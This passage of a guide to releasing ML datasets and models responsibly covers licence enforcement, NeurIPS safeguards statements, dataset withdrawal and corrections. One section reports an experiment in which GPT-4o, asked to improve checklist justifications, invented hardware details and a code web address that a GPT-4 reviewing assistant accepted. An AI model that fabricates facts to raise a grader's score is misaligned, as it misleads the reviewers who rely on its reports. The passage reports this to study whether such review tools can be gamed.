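Developers have hardly tested whether these terms can be enforced. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over harmful use, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but under state law, not the model's licence. Meta sent copyright takedown notices against unofficial copies of its first Llama model, then gave up as the copies multiplied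 and people contested the notices.

Courts have enforced licence conditions on ordinary software. In 2024, a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL. But people had written that software, whereas model weights come from training, so the case is little evidence that courts would enforce licences on weights.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses than leave companies to prohibit them through their usage terms. The EU's new ban on nudification is one such law, and it applies regardless of a model's licence.

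### What terms achieve without a court

Chae and colleagues accept most of these weaknesses but still want more models to have use policies. They argue that a policy can establish what a community regards as acceptable even if nobody can enforce it in court. A policy also gives hosting sites a reason to act. If someone re-uploads a dataset of therapy conversations as training material for a sales chatbot, the original authors can point the site to the clause that forbids this, and the site can remove the copy under its own rules without deciding who owns the copyright.

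Terms are more effective when the developer controls access. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, and cited its usage policies. It did not need a court order because it could close the account itself. Researchers who host a model on their own server can also cut off users who break their terms.

Use restrictions probably also deter people who have something to lose. A hospital or a large company is unlikely to build a product on a forbidden use and risk a court upholding the licence, but an anonymous harasser has no such worry. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, and Chae and colleagues list whether such policies reduce misuse as an open question.

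Usage terms can also deter legitimate researchers. The image-generation company Midjourney once warned in its terms that it would "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers were then testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company removed the warning after they objected. A ban on medical advice might also deter a team that wants to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice. Authors can prevent this by prohibiting only a few specific uses and stating that research and safety testing are allowed.

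### When terms are enough

A licence is more likely to work when the likely misuser can be identified and would mind being identified. For example, if a model that guesses people's emotions from their faces is released for psychology research, the main worry may be that employers will use it to screen job applicants. Employers can be identified, they have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and a rejected applicant can complain. A licence that forbids this use may be all the protection the release needs, provided the full licence text is distributed with the weights.

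Terms can also be enough when the worst outcome is minor, or when people are more likely to misuse the release through ignorance than malice. For example, the licence for a collection of marked school essays might forbid using it to grade real exams. Most teachers who read that condition will respect it, and a school that ignores it can correct the grades.

Terms alone are not enough for a likeness adapter, a set of working exploits or detailed instructions for fraud. The people most likely to misuse these are already willing to break the criminal law, so they are unlikely to obey a licence. In the earlier invented example, a release led to four extra successful frauds, and a gate prevented 1.2 of them. A licence that deterred one fraudster in a hundred would prevent 0.04. At $100,000 per fraud, that reduction is worth $4,000. This may justify the minute it takes to attach the licence, but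 almost all the harm would remain.

Authors who rely on terms alone can truthfully answer Yes to question 11, but terms that nobody checks hardly provide the controlled use that NeurIPS asks for. If a release is high-risk because anonymous criminals could misuse it, a best faith effort has to include a safeguard that works even on people who never read the licence, such as removing the dangerous part, limiting access or withholding the release.

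## Writing the safeguards statement and reviewing it

Authors have to explain under question 11 why they chose a safeguard or decided they didn't need one. They select one of three answers and justify it in one or two sentences, so most of the evidence has to go elsewhere in the paper.

### Choosing between Yes, No and N/A

The difficult choice is usually between Yes and N/A, because safeguards may be the only reason a release is low-risk. It helps to imagine the release without them. If it would still carry little misuse risk, N/A is correct, even if the authors have gated it for another reason.

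| Situation | Answer | What the justification should explain |
|---|---|---|
| The paper releases no data or model | N/A | That there is nothing to protect |
| The release would be low-risk without safeguards | N/A | Why it would not help anyone do serious harm |
| The release would be high-risk, but the authors filtered it, gated it or held part of it back | Yes | What they did, where the paper describes it and what risk remains |
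| The release is high-risk and has no safeguards | No | Why the authors are releasing it anyway |
| The authors have not considered misuse | None yet | They should assess the risk first |

When a team releases a risky model without safeguards, answering No and explaining why is better than giving an N/A that is hard to justify. For example, a team releasing a model that finds flaws in old factory controllers could explain that the manufacturers have stopped issuing fixes, that thousands of small factories need the model and nobody could vet them all, and that attackers already have similar tools. Reviewers can then discuss this argument, even if they reject it.

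### What the justification should contain

A complete justification covers what the authors are releasing, the most likely misuse, what the release would let people do that they can't already, the safeguard, and the risk that remains. Authors often forget to list everything they are releasing. A paper may come with a dataset, an adapter and an online demonstration. If the justification covers only the dataset, the reviewer has to guess about the other two.

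A harmless release needs only a few words, such as "These algebra problems teach less than a school textbook". For a riskier release, the two sentences should summarise the case and point to a section or appendix with the details.

### Justifications that don't address the release

The six answers discussed here are examples from 2025 and 2026 papers and can't show how common each fault is. There seems to be no systematic study of whether authors answer question 11 correctly. The closest is a 2024 experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, in which many authors answered N/A to this question, but it did not establish how many of them were right.

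*ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge from a paper's text whether other scientists could reproduce its results. It answers N/A to the safeguards question because "our method and released dataset do not have a risk of misuse". That is probably true, since the release consists of code, the identifiers of 213 open-access articles and the system's output for them. But a paper about nerve agents could include the same sentence, so a reviewer should ask what the dataset contains and who might misuse it. One concern is that an editor might reject papers because of the system's scores, which were only 61% accurate. That would be careless use rather than deliberate harm, so it belongs under question 10, where the paper discusses the effects on peer review.

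*FormCoach* (Zuo, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can correct people's posture during exercise. It justifies N/A by saying that it "uses publicly open datasets and models". However, question 11 concerns what authors release, not what they use. The team releases 1,700 pairs of exercise videos with experts' corrections, made from an existing dataset, Fit3D. A reviewer should ask whether Fit3D's terms allow this, whether the people in the videos agreed to it and whether their faces are visible. Exercise videos seem unlikely to help anyone do harm, so N/A would probably still be justified after these checks.

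### Safeguards against a different problem

In *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, Li (2026) wrote up to 18 short reasoning puzzles and looked for ways of presenting them that made language models give wrong answers. Li answers N/A for the safeguards statement, explaining that the paper releases no model weights, scraped datasets or "high-risk generative assets". Li also leaves the models' raw responses out of the public files until it is clear that the models' terms allow sharing them.

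This is much more informative, because readers learn exactly what is missing and why. But Li withholds the responses because of licensing, which has nothing to do with misuse. Li could have made a simpler case for N/A by describing what the paper does release, mainly a few harmless puzzles and the code to run them. Li handles the licensing problem well elsewhere in the checklist, answering No to the questions on open data and licences and giving reasons for both. A reviewer should ask how others can check the results without the responses. Li publishes a hash of each response, which lets anyone who has the text confirm that it is unaltered, but everyone else has to run the models again.

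*AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar restriction but answers Yes. The dataset records how AI agents repair software and helps explain why the agents' rankings change when a different evaluator scores them. The team publishes a subset of 12,000 entries openly and controls access to the full records, because some contain output from commercial models that the team may not redistribute. The team also lists checks that protect the benchmark's scores from gaming.

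Hu and colleagues write that the release is not a high-risk generative model. If the records are not high-risk either, the answer should be N/A. A reviewer can settle this by asking which harmful act each safeguard is meant to prevent. Readers who see "controlled access" listed as a safeguard may conclude that such records are dangerous and gate harmless ones of their own. In the NeurIPS datasets track, a licensing restriction would also fit poorly under the exception that allows gates for the public good. The open subset makes this less of a problem, since it ranks the agents in much the same order as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order).

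### Safeguards that match the harm

Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026), in *Cephalonauts One*, release about 30 hours of brain scans from each of three volunteers, recorded while they listened to French podcasts. They answer Yes and explain that brain recordings are sensitive medical data and that the volunteers consented to sharing them. Users must request access through Hugging Face and accept terms that forbid them to identify or contact the volunteers. The terms also require anyone who passes the data on to do so under the same conditions. These rules address specific ways somebody could harm the volunteers.

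The researchers say less about the remaining risk. A reviewer could ask who approves requests and on what grounds, and how easily an acquaintance could recognise one of only three volunteers. A reviewer could also ask whether the data could help someone read a stranger's thoughts, which will worry many readers. That seems unlikely for now. The team trained a separate decoder for each volunteer on about 27 hours of that person's own scans. Given about 2,000 podcast segments, the decoders ranked the right one in their top ten only 22% to 27% of the time. The researchers could have added a sentence about this to tell readers what the release adds.

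Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also answer Yes in *HABIT*, which releases 164 hours of recordings of people working beside a robot. They blur all faces, store names and consent forms separately, and let participants ask for their recordings to be removed. In an appendix, they promise to delete such recordings from every copy they control within fourteen business days. They describe the remaining risk well by admitting that they cannot recall copies other people have already downloaded.

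Song and colleagues also measured how blurring faces affected performance. They retrained a robot model on blurred video and tested it 20 times on each of six tasks. On every task, its number of successes was within one of the original model's, so they had no scientific reason to publish the faces.

A reviewer should still ask how many faces the blurring missed. Only about ten people took part, and their bodies and clothes remain visible, so colleagues may recognise them anyway. The participants were also employees of the institution that made the dataset, so they may not have felt free to refuse, although the researchers guaranteed in writing that refusing would not affect their performance evaluations. The dataset might not have been high-risk even without safeguards, so answering N/A would also have been defensible, but answering Yes gives readers more useful information.

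### Two model answers

The first invented example is a hand-written benchmark released with an adapter that scores solutions. The answer is N/A:

> We are openly releasing 1,200 hand-written physics questions and an adapter that scores solutions to them. Students could use these to cheat on homework, but textbooks and public chatbots already give them more help. The remaining risk is that someone uses the scorer for another purpose. We tested it on picking out convincing scam emails, and it did no better than the base model (Appendix C).

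The justification names a realistic misuse, compares it with what students can already do, and reports a test that a reviewer can look up. It does not rely on the adapter's small size. Most scorers of physics solutions don't need such a test, and a team without one could explain that it trained the scorer only on physics. This justification would not work if the questions were about growing dangerous viruses, or if the team had trained the scorer to recognise persuasive writing.

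The second example is a set of 400,000 photographs of shop signs, scraped from the web to train models that read text in pictures. The answer is Yes:

> We release 400,000 scraped photographs of shop signs. Someone could search them for identifiable people more easily than the original websites, so we removed location tags and all images with detected faces or number plates, after checking every file against lists of known abuse images. We then checked 3,000 random remaining images and found no recognisable people, so we estimate that at most about 0.1% of the images (400) show one. People can ask us to remove their images (Section 4).

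The answer is Yes because the unfiltered photographs could have contained illegal images and thousands of passers-by. The 0.1% figure comes from the rule of three. A reviewer should check in Section 4 that the authors drew the sample at random after filtering, and ask who decided what counts as recognisable. A statement that said only "We removed unsafe images" would give the reviewer nothing to check.

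### Documents that support the answer

Many people who download a dataset never read the paper, let alone its checklist. The same information therefore needs to accompany the files.

NeurIPS now requires some of this in its datasets track. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that every dataset must come with Responsible AI metadata. Authors put this in the dataset's Croissant file, a standard description that software can read. The required fields include limitations, possible biases and intended use, and authors can link to the paper where necessary. NeurIPS flags datasets without the metadata during review.

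NeurIPS warns that the recommended hosting sites fill in only the basic Croissant fields, so authors have to add the others themselves, which they can do with NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*. Under limitations, the editor prompts them for the tasks the dataset was not designed for and the conditions under which they expect it to fail. A separate NeurIPS tool checks that the file is valid and has every required field, but it can't check whether the entries are true.

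Vanschoren and colleagues hope that the metadata will reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. It will probably be most useful to well-meaning researchers who might otherwise use a dataset for the wrong purpose. A list of limitations won't deter a fraudster, so the metadata supports a safeguards statement but is a weak safeguard by itself. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) also exempts from the rule contributions that consist of an executable environment or code instead of a fixed dataset.

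Authors can describe an adapter in a model card, a structured summary that usually appears on the download page. The card should list the base model, the training data, the licence, any tests for misuse and the uses to avoid. A data card does the same for a dataset. Reviewers should compare the download page with the checklist, which takes a minute or two. If the authors write in the checklist that they allow only research use, but the download page offers the files under CC BY, the safeguard is not in place, because CC BY also permits commercial use.

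For datasets larger than 4 gigabytes, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to provide a small sample so that reviewers can inspect the quality. Reviewers should ask how the authors chose the sample, because a hand-picked one does not show what the filters missed. If the data are gated for ethical reasons on an institution's own platform, NeurIPS lets the authors reveal their identities to reviewers, since the platform would identify them anyway.

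ACL conferences also publish completed checklists. Accepted papers have carried them as appendices since the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. The organisers expect authors to take more care when everyone can read their answers. Researchers could also use the published checklists for the systematic study that is still missing.

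### The 2024 checklist assistant

In 2024 NeurIPS tested whether a language model could help authors check their answers to its paper checklist. Goldberg and colleagues invited authors to upload their papers before the submission deadline, and received 234 submissions of 184 different papers. For each of the 15 checklist questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 read the authors' answer, the justification and the paper's text, then wrote comments and gave a score. Only the authors saw the results.

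For every author, the assistant marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 checklist answers as needing improvement, so its ratings did little to distinguish good checklists from bad ones. Still, about 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it found it useful, and about the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate comments and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

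In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice, and in 39 of these they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before, though longer ones are not necessarily better.

The researchers then tested how easily authors could cheat. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications up to three times, using the assistant's comments but leaving the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. For example, GPT-4o described hardware that wasn't in the paper and made up a web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the tool could help authors but "may be a poor substitute for human review".

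GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so these error rates are mainly of historical interest. A current model would probably detect when hardware details are missing from the paper. But the assistant also ignored external links, and no model can confirm that a gate or filter exists without checking the release. Authors can reasonably ask a model whether their justification leaves out the most likely misuse or the remaining risk, as long as they supply the facts themselves.

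### When a paper goes to ethics review

A paper goes to ethics review when one of its ordinary reviewers flags a possible violation of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. This also applies to the datasets track, which follows the same overall reviewing process as the main track (NeurIPS, 2026). Good reasons to flag a paper are an N/A for an obviously dangerous release, a claimed safeguard that does not exist, or sensitive data about people who never agreed to share it. A No or N/A under question 11 is not in itself a reason to flag a paper.

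The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines suggest further questions. Could the data embarrass or degrade somebody? Can people have themselves removed from the dataset? If the research involves children or vulnerable adults, what protects them? The guidelines also advise authors to replace a harmful application that is incidental to the method. Their extreme example is replacing the classification of people's ethnicity with the classification of birds.

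Reviewers can often settle a doubt by asking the authors, for example, whether the people in the exercise videos agreed to the new release. But a reviewer should immediately flag a dataset that offers patients' faces for open download, because the harm starts as soon as somebody copies the files.

In 2023, area chairs decided whether to reject a paper on ethical grounds after hearing the ethics reviewers' recommendations. That year's guidelines acknowledge that laws differ between countries and that some researchers have no formal ethics board. Researchers who used an informal process should explain how they protected participants. Song and colleagues did this for their robot recordings. Before recording began, three people in different roles, including a senior leader from outside the data-collection team, reviewed six kinds of risk and signed a record. An ethics reviewer might accept this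 arrangement but still ask whether the senior leader was independent enough, since the participants were the organisation's employees.

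## After release: corrections, withdrawal and looser terms

Authors can quickly remove a gate that proves unnecessary, but if they regret releasing a dataset openly, they can delete only their own copy. Other people's copies remain, along with any datasets and models made from them.

It can therefore make sense to start with a temporary gate, but only if a serious problem is reasonably likely to emerge. Suppose there is a chance q that one emerges in the first year, that it would do damage D if the release were open, and that a gate would prevent a share e of this damage. Gating the release for that year is worth its cost C if

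q × e × D > C

A gate that prevents 30% of $1 million in damage and costs legitimate users $20,000 in time is worthwhile only if q is above 6.7%. Few research releases come close to that, so most can be open from the first day.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

The best evidence on what withdrawal achieves comes from face and person recognition. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied two datasets that their creators took offline in April 2019. DukeMTMC, from Duke University, contained video for tracking people across cameras, and its creators had broken the rules of the university's ethics board. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs of "celebrities", some of them private individuals, scraped from the web without consent. They also included Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a face recognition benchmark from 2007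 that was still available, for comparison over a longer period.

The researchers listed datasets and models derived from each of the three datasets, then searched for papers citing the originals or the derivatives. One of them read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which ones used the data and in what form. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. This scales up to about 270 and 365 uses in the year after the withdrawals. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that were not on their list and could not see private use by companies.

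Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of which used a derived dataset. MS-Celeb-1M was still available in full on two file-sharing and archive sites. Five datasets derived from it were also available, as were 20 code repositories containing models trained on it.

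Derivatives can also create risks that the original did not have. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives and found that 21 made a new application possible. For example, one team added face masks to the LFW photographs to help software recognise people who cover their faces.

The creators of the two withdrawn datasets did little to discourage further use. Microsoft left filler text on its website and told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", while Duke's page stopped working. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared six full or partial withdrawals and found only one, Tiny Images, in which the creators publicly asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Yet this collection of 80 million small pictures, some labelled with slurs, also stayed in circulation, so a clear notice is not enough by itself.

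There seems to be no newer count on this scale, but later cases fit the pattern. NudeNet remained on a file-sharing site for six years, and many of the likeness adapters that Civitai deleted in 2025 soon reappeared on Hugging Face.

### How to correct a release

WildChat's creators still maintain the dataset. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, collected its million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Software removed names and email addresses, but other researchers found sensitive information that it had missed. They told the creators, who took steps to remove it, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The creators also redact conversations on request, and the latest version omits some users who asked to be removed, as *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports.

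Most of this takes little work if the authors prepare for it:

1. Name a contact. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, recommend making one person responsible for questions and problems, ideally one of the creators. A laboratory's shared email address is a useful addition, because students graduate.

2. Set a time limit for acting on reports. In an invented example, Luccioni and colleagues give hosting sites 30 days to remove a dataset of faces and allow 15 days to answer an appeal. That is reasonable for a dataset with questionable labels but far too slow for somebody's home address. Authors can take a suspicious file offline the same day and decide later whether to restore it.

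3. Publish the correction as a new version with its own number. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed a standard form for documenting data, recommends updating the documentation too. If the old version merely contains mistakes, it should stay available so that others can check earlier results. If it contains private or illegal material, the authors should remove it.

4. Post a public notice at the original address explaining what changed, why, and whether users should delete old copies. A digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference of the kind that journals use, can lead to this notice even after the data are gone. For harmful content, the notice should give the type and number of items without identifying them, for the same reason that LAION hid its illegal links among millions of other deletions.

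5. Tell known users. Authors who gated the release have a list of email addresses. Authors of an open release can only look for papers and derived datasets that mention it, and write to the people responsible.

Corrections to a dataset often fail to reach the datasets derived from it. NYU DICE Lab had at least seven datasets derived from WildChat on Hugging Face, several with almost a million rows. UMass Unity's *Wildchat* page describes a copy on a university computing cluster that came from a third party's repository in July 2024. If a WildChat user asks for a conversation to be removed, it stays in these copies until somebody updates them.

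*The Garden of Forking Prompts* avoids this problem by requiring users of its derived data to fetch the conversations from the official WildChat dataset. Later downloads then exclude anything Ai2 has deleted, but later researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment exactly.

Correcting a dataset doesn't change the models that people have already trained on it. Luccioni and colleagues describe a US settlement that required the company Ever to delete its customers' photographs and the models trained on them. Researchers who find private material in their training data should at least check whether their model can reproduce it.

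### What a correction does to scores

Even a small correction can make benchmark scores hard to compare. Longjohn and colleagues cite Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements. After it had been in use for years, researchers discovered that several versions were circulating with different numbers for a few flowers, so published scores on Iris are not necessarily comparable.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and model A answers 800 correctly, for a score of 80%. Its creators then remove 100 questions because they reveal too much about a dangerous subject. Model A had answered 95 of these correctly, so its score on the new version is 705 out of 900, or 78.3%. Model B, tested only on the new version, scores 79%. That is lower than A's published score of 80%, but B did better than A on the 900 questions they both answered.

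Benchmark authors can avoid this confusion by keeping each model's answer to every question. When they remove questions or correct the answer key, they can then recalculate old scores without running the models again. Rewritten questions require new runs. Papers should give the benchmark's version number next to the score.

Some researchers will keep using the original version of a dataset after it has been corrected. Luccioni and colleagues describe a study of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image benchmarks, which found that up to 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. The team replaced the duplicates and published a cleaned version, but many researchers still use the original. One reason may be that they want to compare their results with those in earlier papers. Authors can make switching easier by publishing recalculated scores for well-known models with the correction.

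### What NeurIPS requires

In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS rules out using withdrawn datasets, except for audits and criticism, and expects authors to confirm with a dataset's creators that it is still available. It also keeps a list of known withdrawn datasets, which helps because, as Peng and colleagues found, a withdrawn dataset may survive under a different name.

Reviewers can undermine such a rule by asking for a comparison with earlier work that used a withdrawn dataset. The 2021 *Reviewer Guidelines* for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, added advice on papers that use withdrawn datasets. Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a conference helpdesk page, makes it a policy violation for reviewers to require a comparison on withdrawn data. Authors who think they need such data must explain why in detail.

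NeurIPS also restricts changes to new datasets in its Evaluations and Datasets track. Authors may edit their data freely until the submission deadline, after which NeurIPS runs automated checks. Until the proceedings appear, NeurIPS may remove a paper from the conference or its proceedings if the dataset later changes in a way that invalidates the reviews.

Authors who discover a passport scan during review should still remove it at once. Deleting a few items from a large dataset would hardly invalidate a review, and they can tell the reviewers what they removed. They should save improvements such as new questions for a second version after publication.

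### How Ai2 loosened its terms

In August 2023, Ai2 released Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens of text for training language models. In the Dolma data sheet (2023), Ai2 classed it as a medium-risk artifact under its own ImpACT licences, which set different terms for low, medium and high risk. Under the medium-risk terms, people could use the data and share what they made from it, but not pass on the data itself. Anyone who shared a derivative had to impose Ai2's use restrictions on its users. Researchers also had to provide contact information to get Dolma, according to The Decoder.

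Eight months later, Ai2 replaced these terms with ODC-BY, an open data licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute Dolma if they credit the source. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had been using Dolma in unexpected ways, such as predicting what closed models were trained on, training multilingual models and testing cheaper training methods. Their feedback convinced Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible licence.

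All these reasons concern usefulness. Ai2 did not say that Dolma had become less risky, and it acknowledged that its tools for removing personal information and hateful content were imperfect. It also did not say in the notice whether the old restrictions had prevented any misuse. At about the same time, Ai2 (2024) announced a new version with more precise filtering of web pages, but did not give this as a reason for the change.

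People who had downloaded Dolma under the old licence could use their copies under the new one, and those who had made derivatives could keep the derivatives' existing licence or choose another. Tightening the terms would have been much harder, because people with an openly licensed copy could generally have kept using it under the open terms.

Ai2 also released WildChat under an ImpACT licence at first, but *WildFeedback* (2024), a later study that used the data, lists it under ODC-BY. Ai2's notice about Dolma doesn't mention WildChat, so the reasons for this change may have been different. After Dolma's switch, Ai2 still released *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark built from real users' questions, under the ImpACT licence for low-risk releases.

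WildChat's users agreed to let Ai2 publish their conversations for research, but ODC-BY also permits other uses. Authors who want to loosen the terms on personal data should first check whether the participants' consent covers the new uses.

### When to reopen the decision

A release can become riskier even if nobody changes it. When LFW was new, face recognition was too inaccurate for most commercial uses. The best accuracy on LFW's easiest task rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by the time of Peng and colleagues' study. Commercial systems produced only 3 of the 38 results added to the LFW website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Until 2019, the website carried no warning against using LFW to judge whether a system was suitable for commercial use.

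Several kinds of event are good reasons to look at a release again:

| Event | What to check | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Much more capable models appear | Do they already provide what the authors withheld, or can they do more harm with what is public? | Loosen in the first case, hold back more of the next version in the second |
| Someone finds private, illegal or dangerous content | Are there similar items? | Remove it, search for more and publish a new version |
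| Developers fix a security flaw | Have most users installed the fix? | Publish the withheld material |
| Someone misuses the release | Which step did it make easier, and are there substitutes? | Gate or withdraw that part and tell known users |
| People start using it for a new purpose | Do the terms and warnings cover this use? | Update them |
| The maintainer leaves or funding ends | Who will answer reports and requests? | Hand it over, or withdraw it with a notice |

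Withdrawing an open release after someone misuses it is still worthwhile if new misusers would struggle to find another copy. But a lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody has misused it, because people who use a release for fraud rarely cite it.

For an arithmetic benchmark, reading the occasional email is enough. A gated release is worth reviewing about once a year, because people who need the data may give up without complaining. Authors can set a date when access will open unless someone gives a current reason to keep it restricted.
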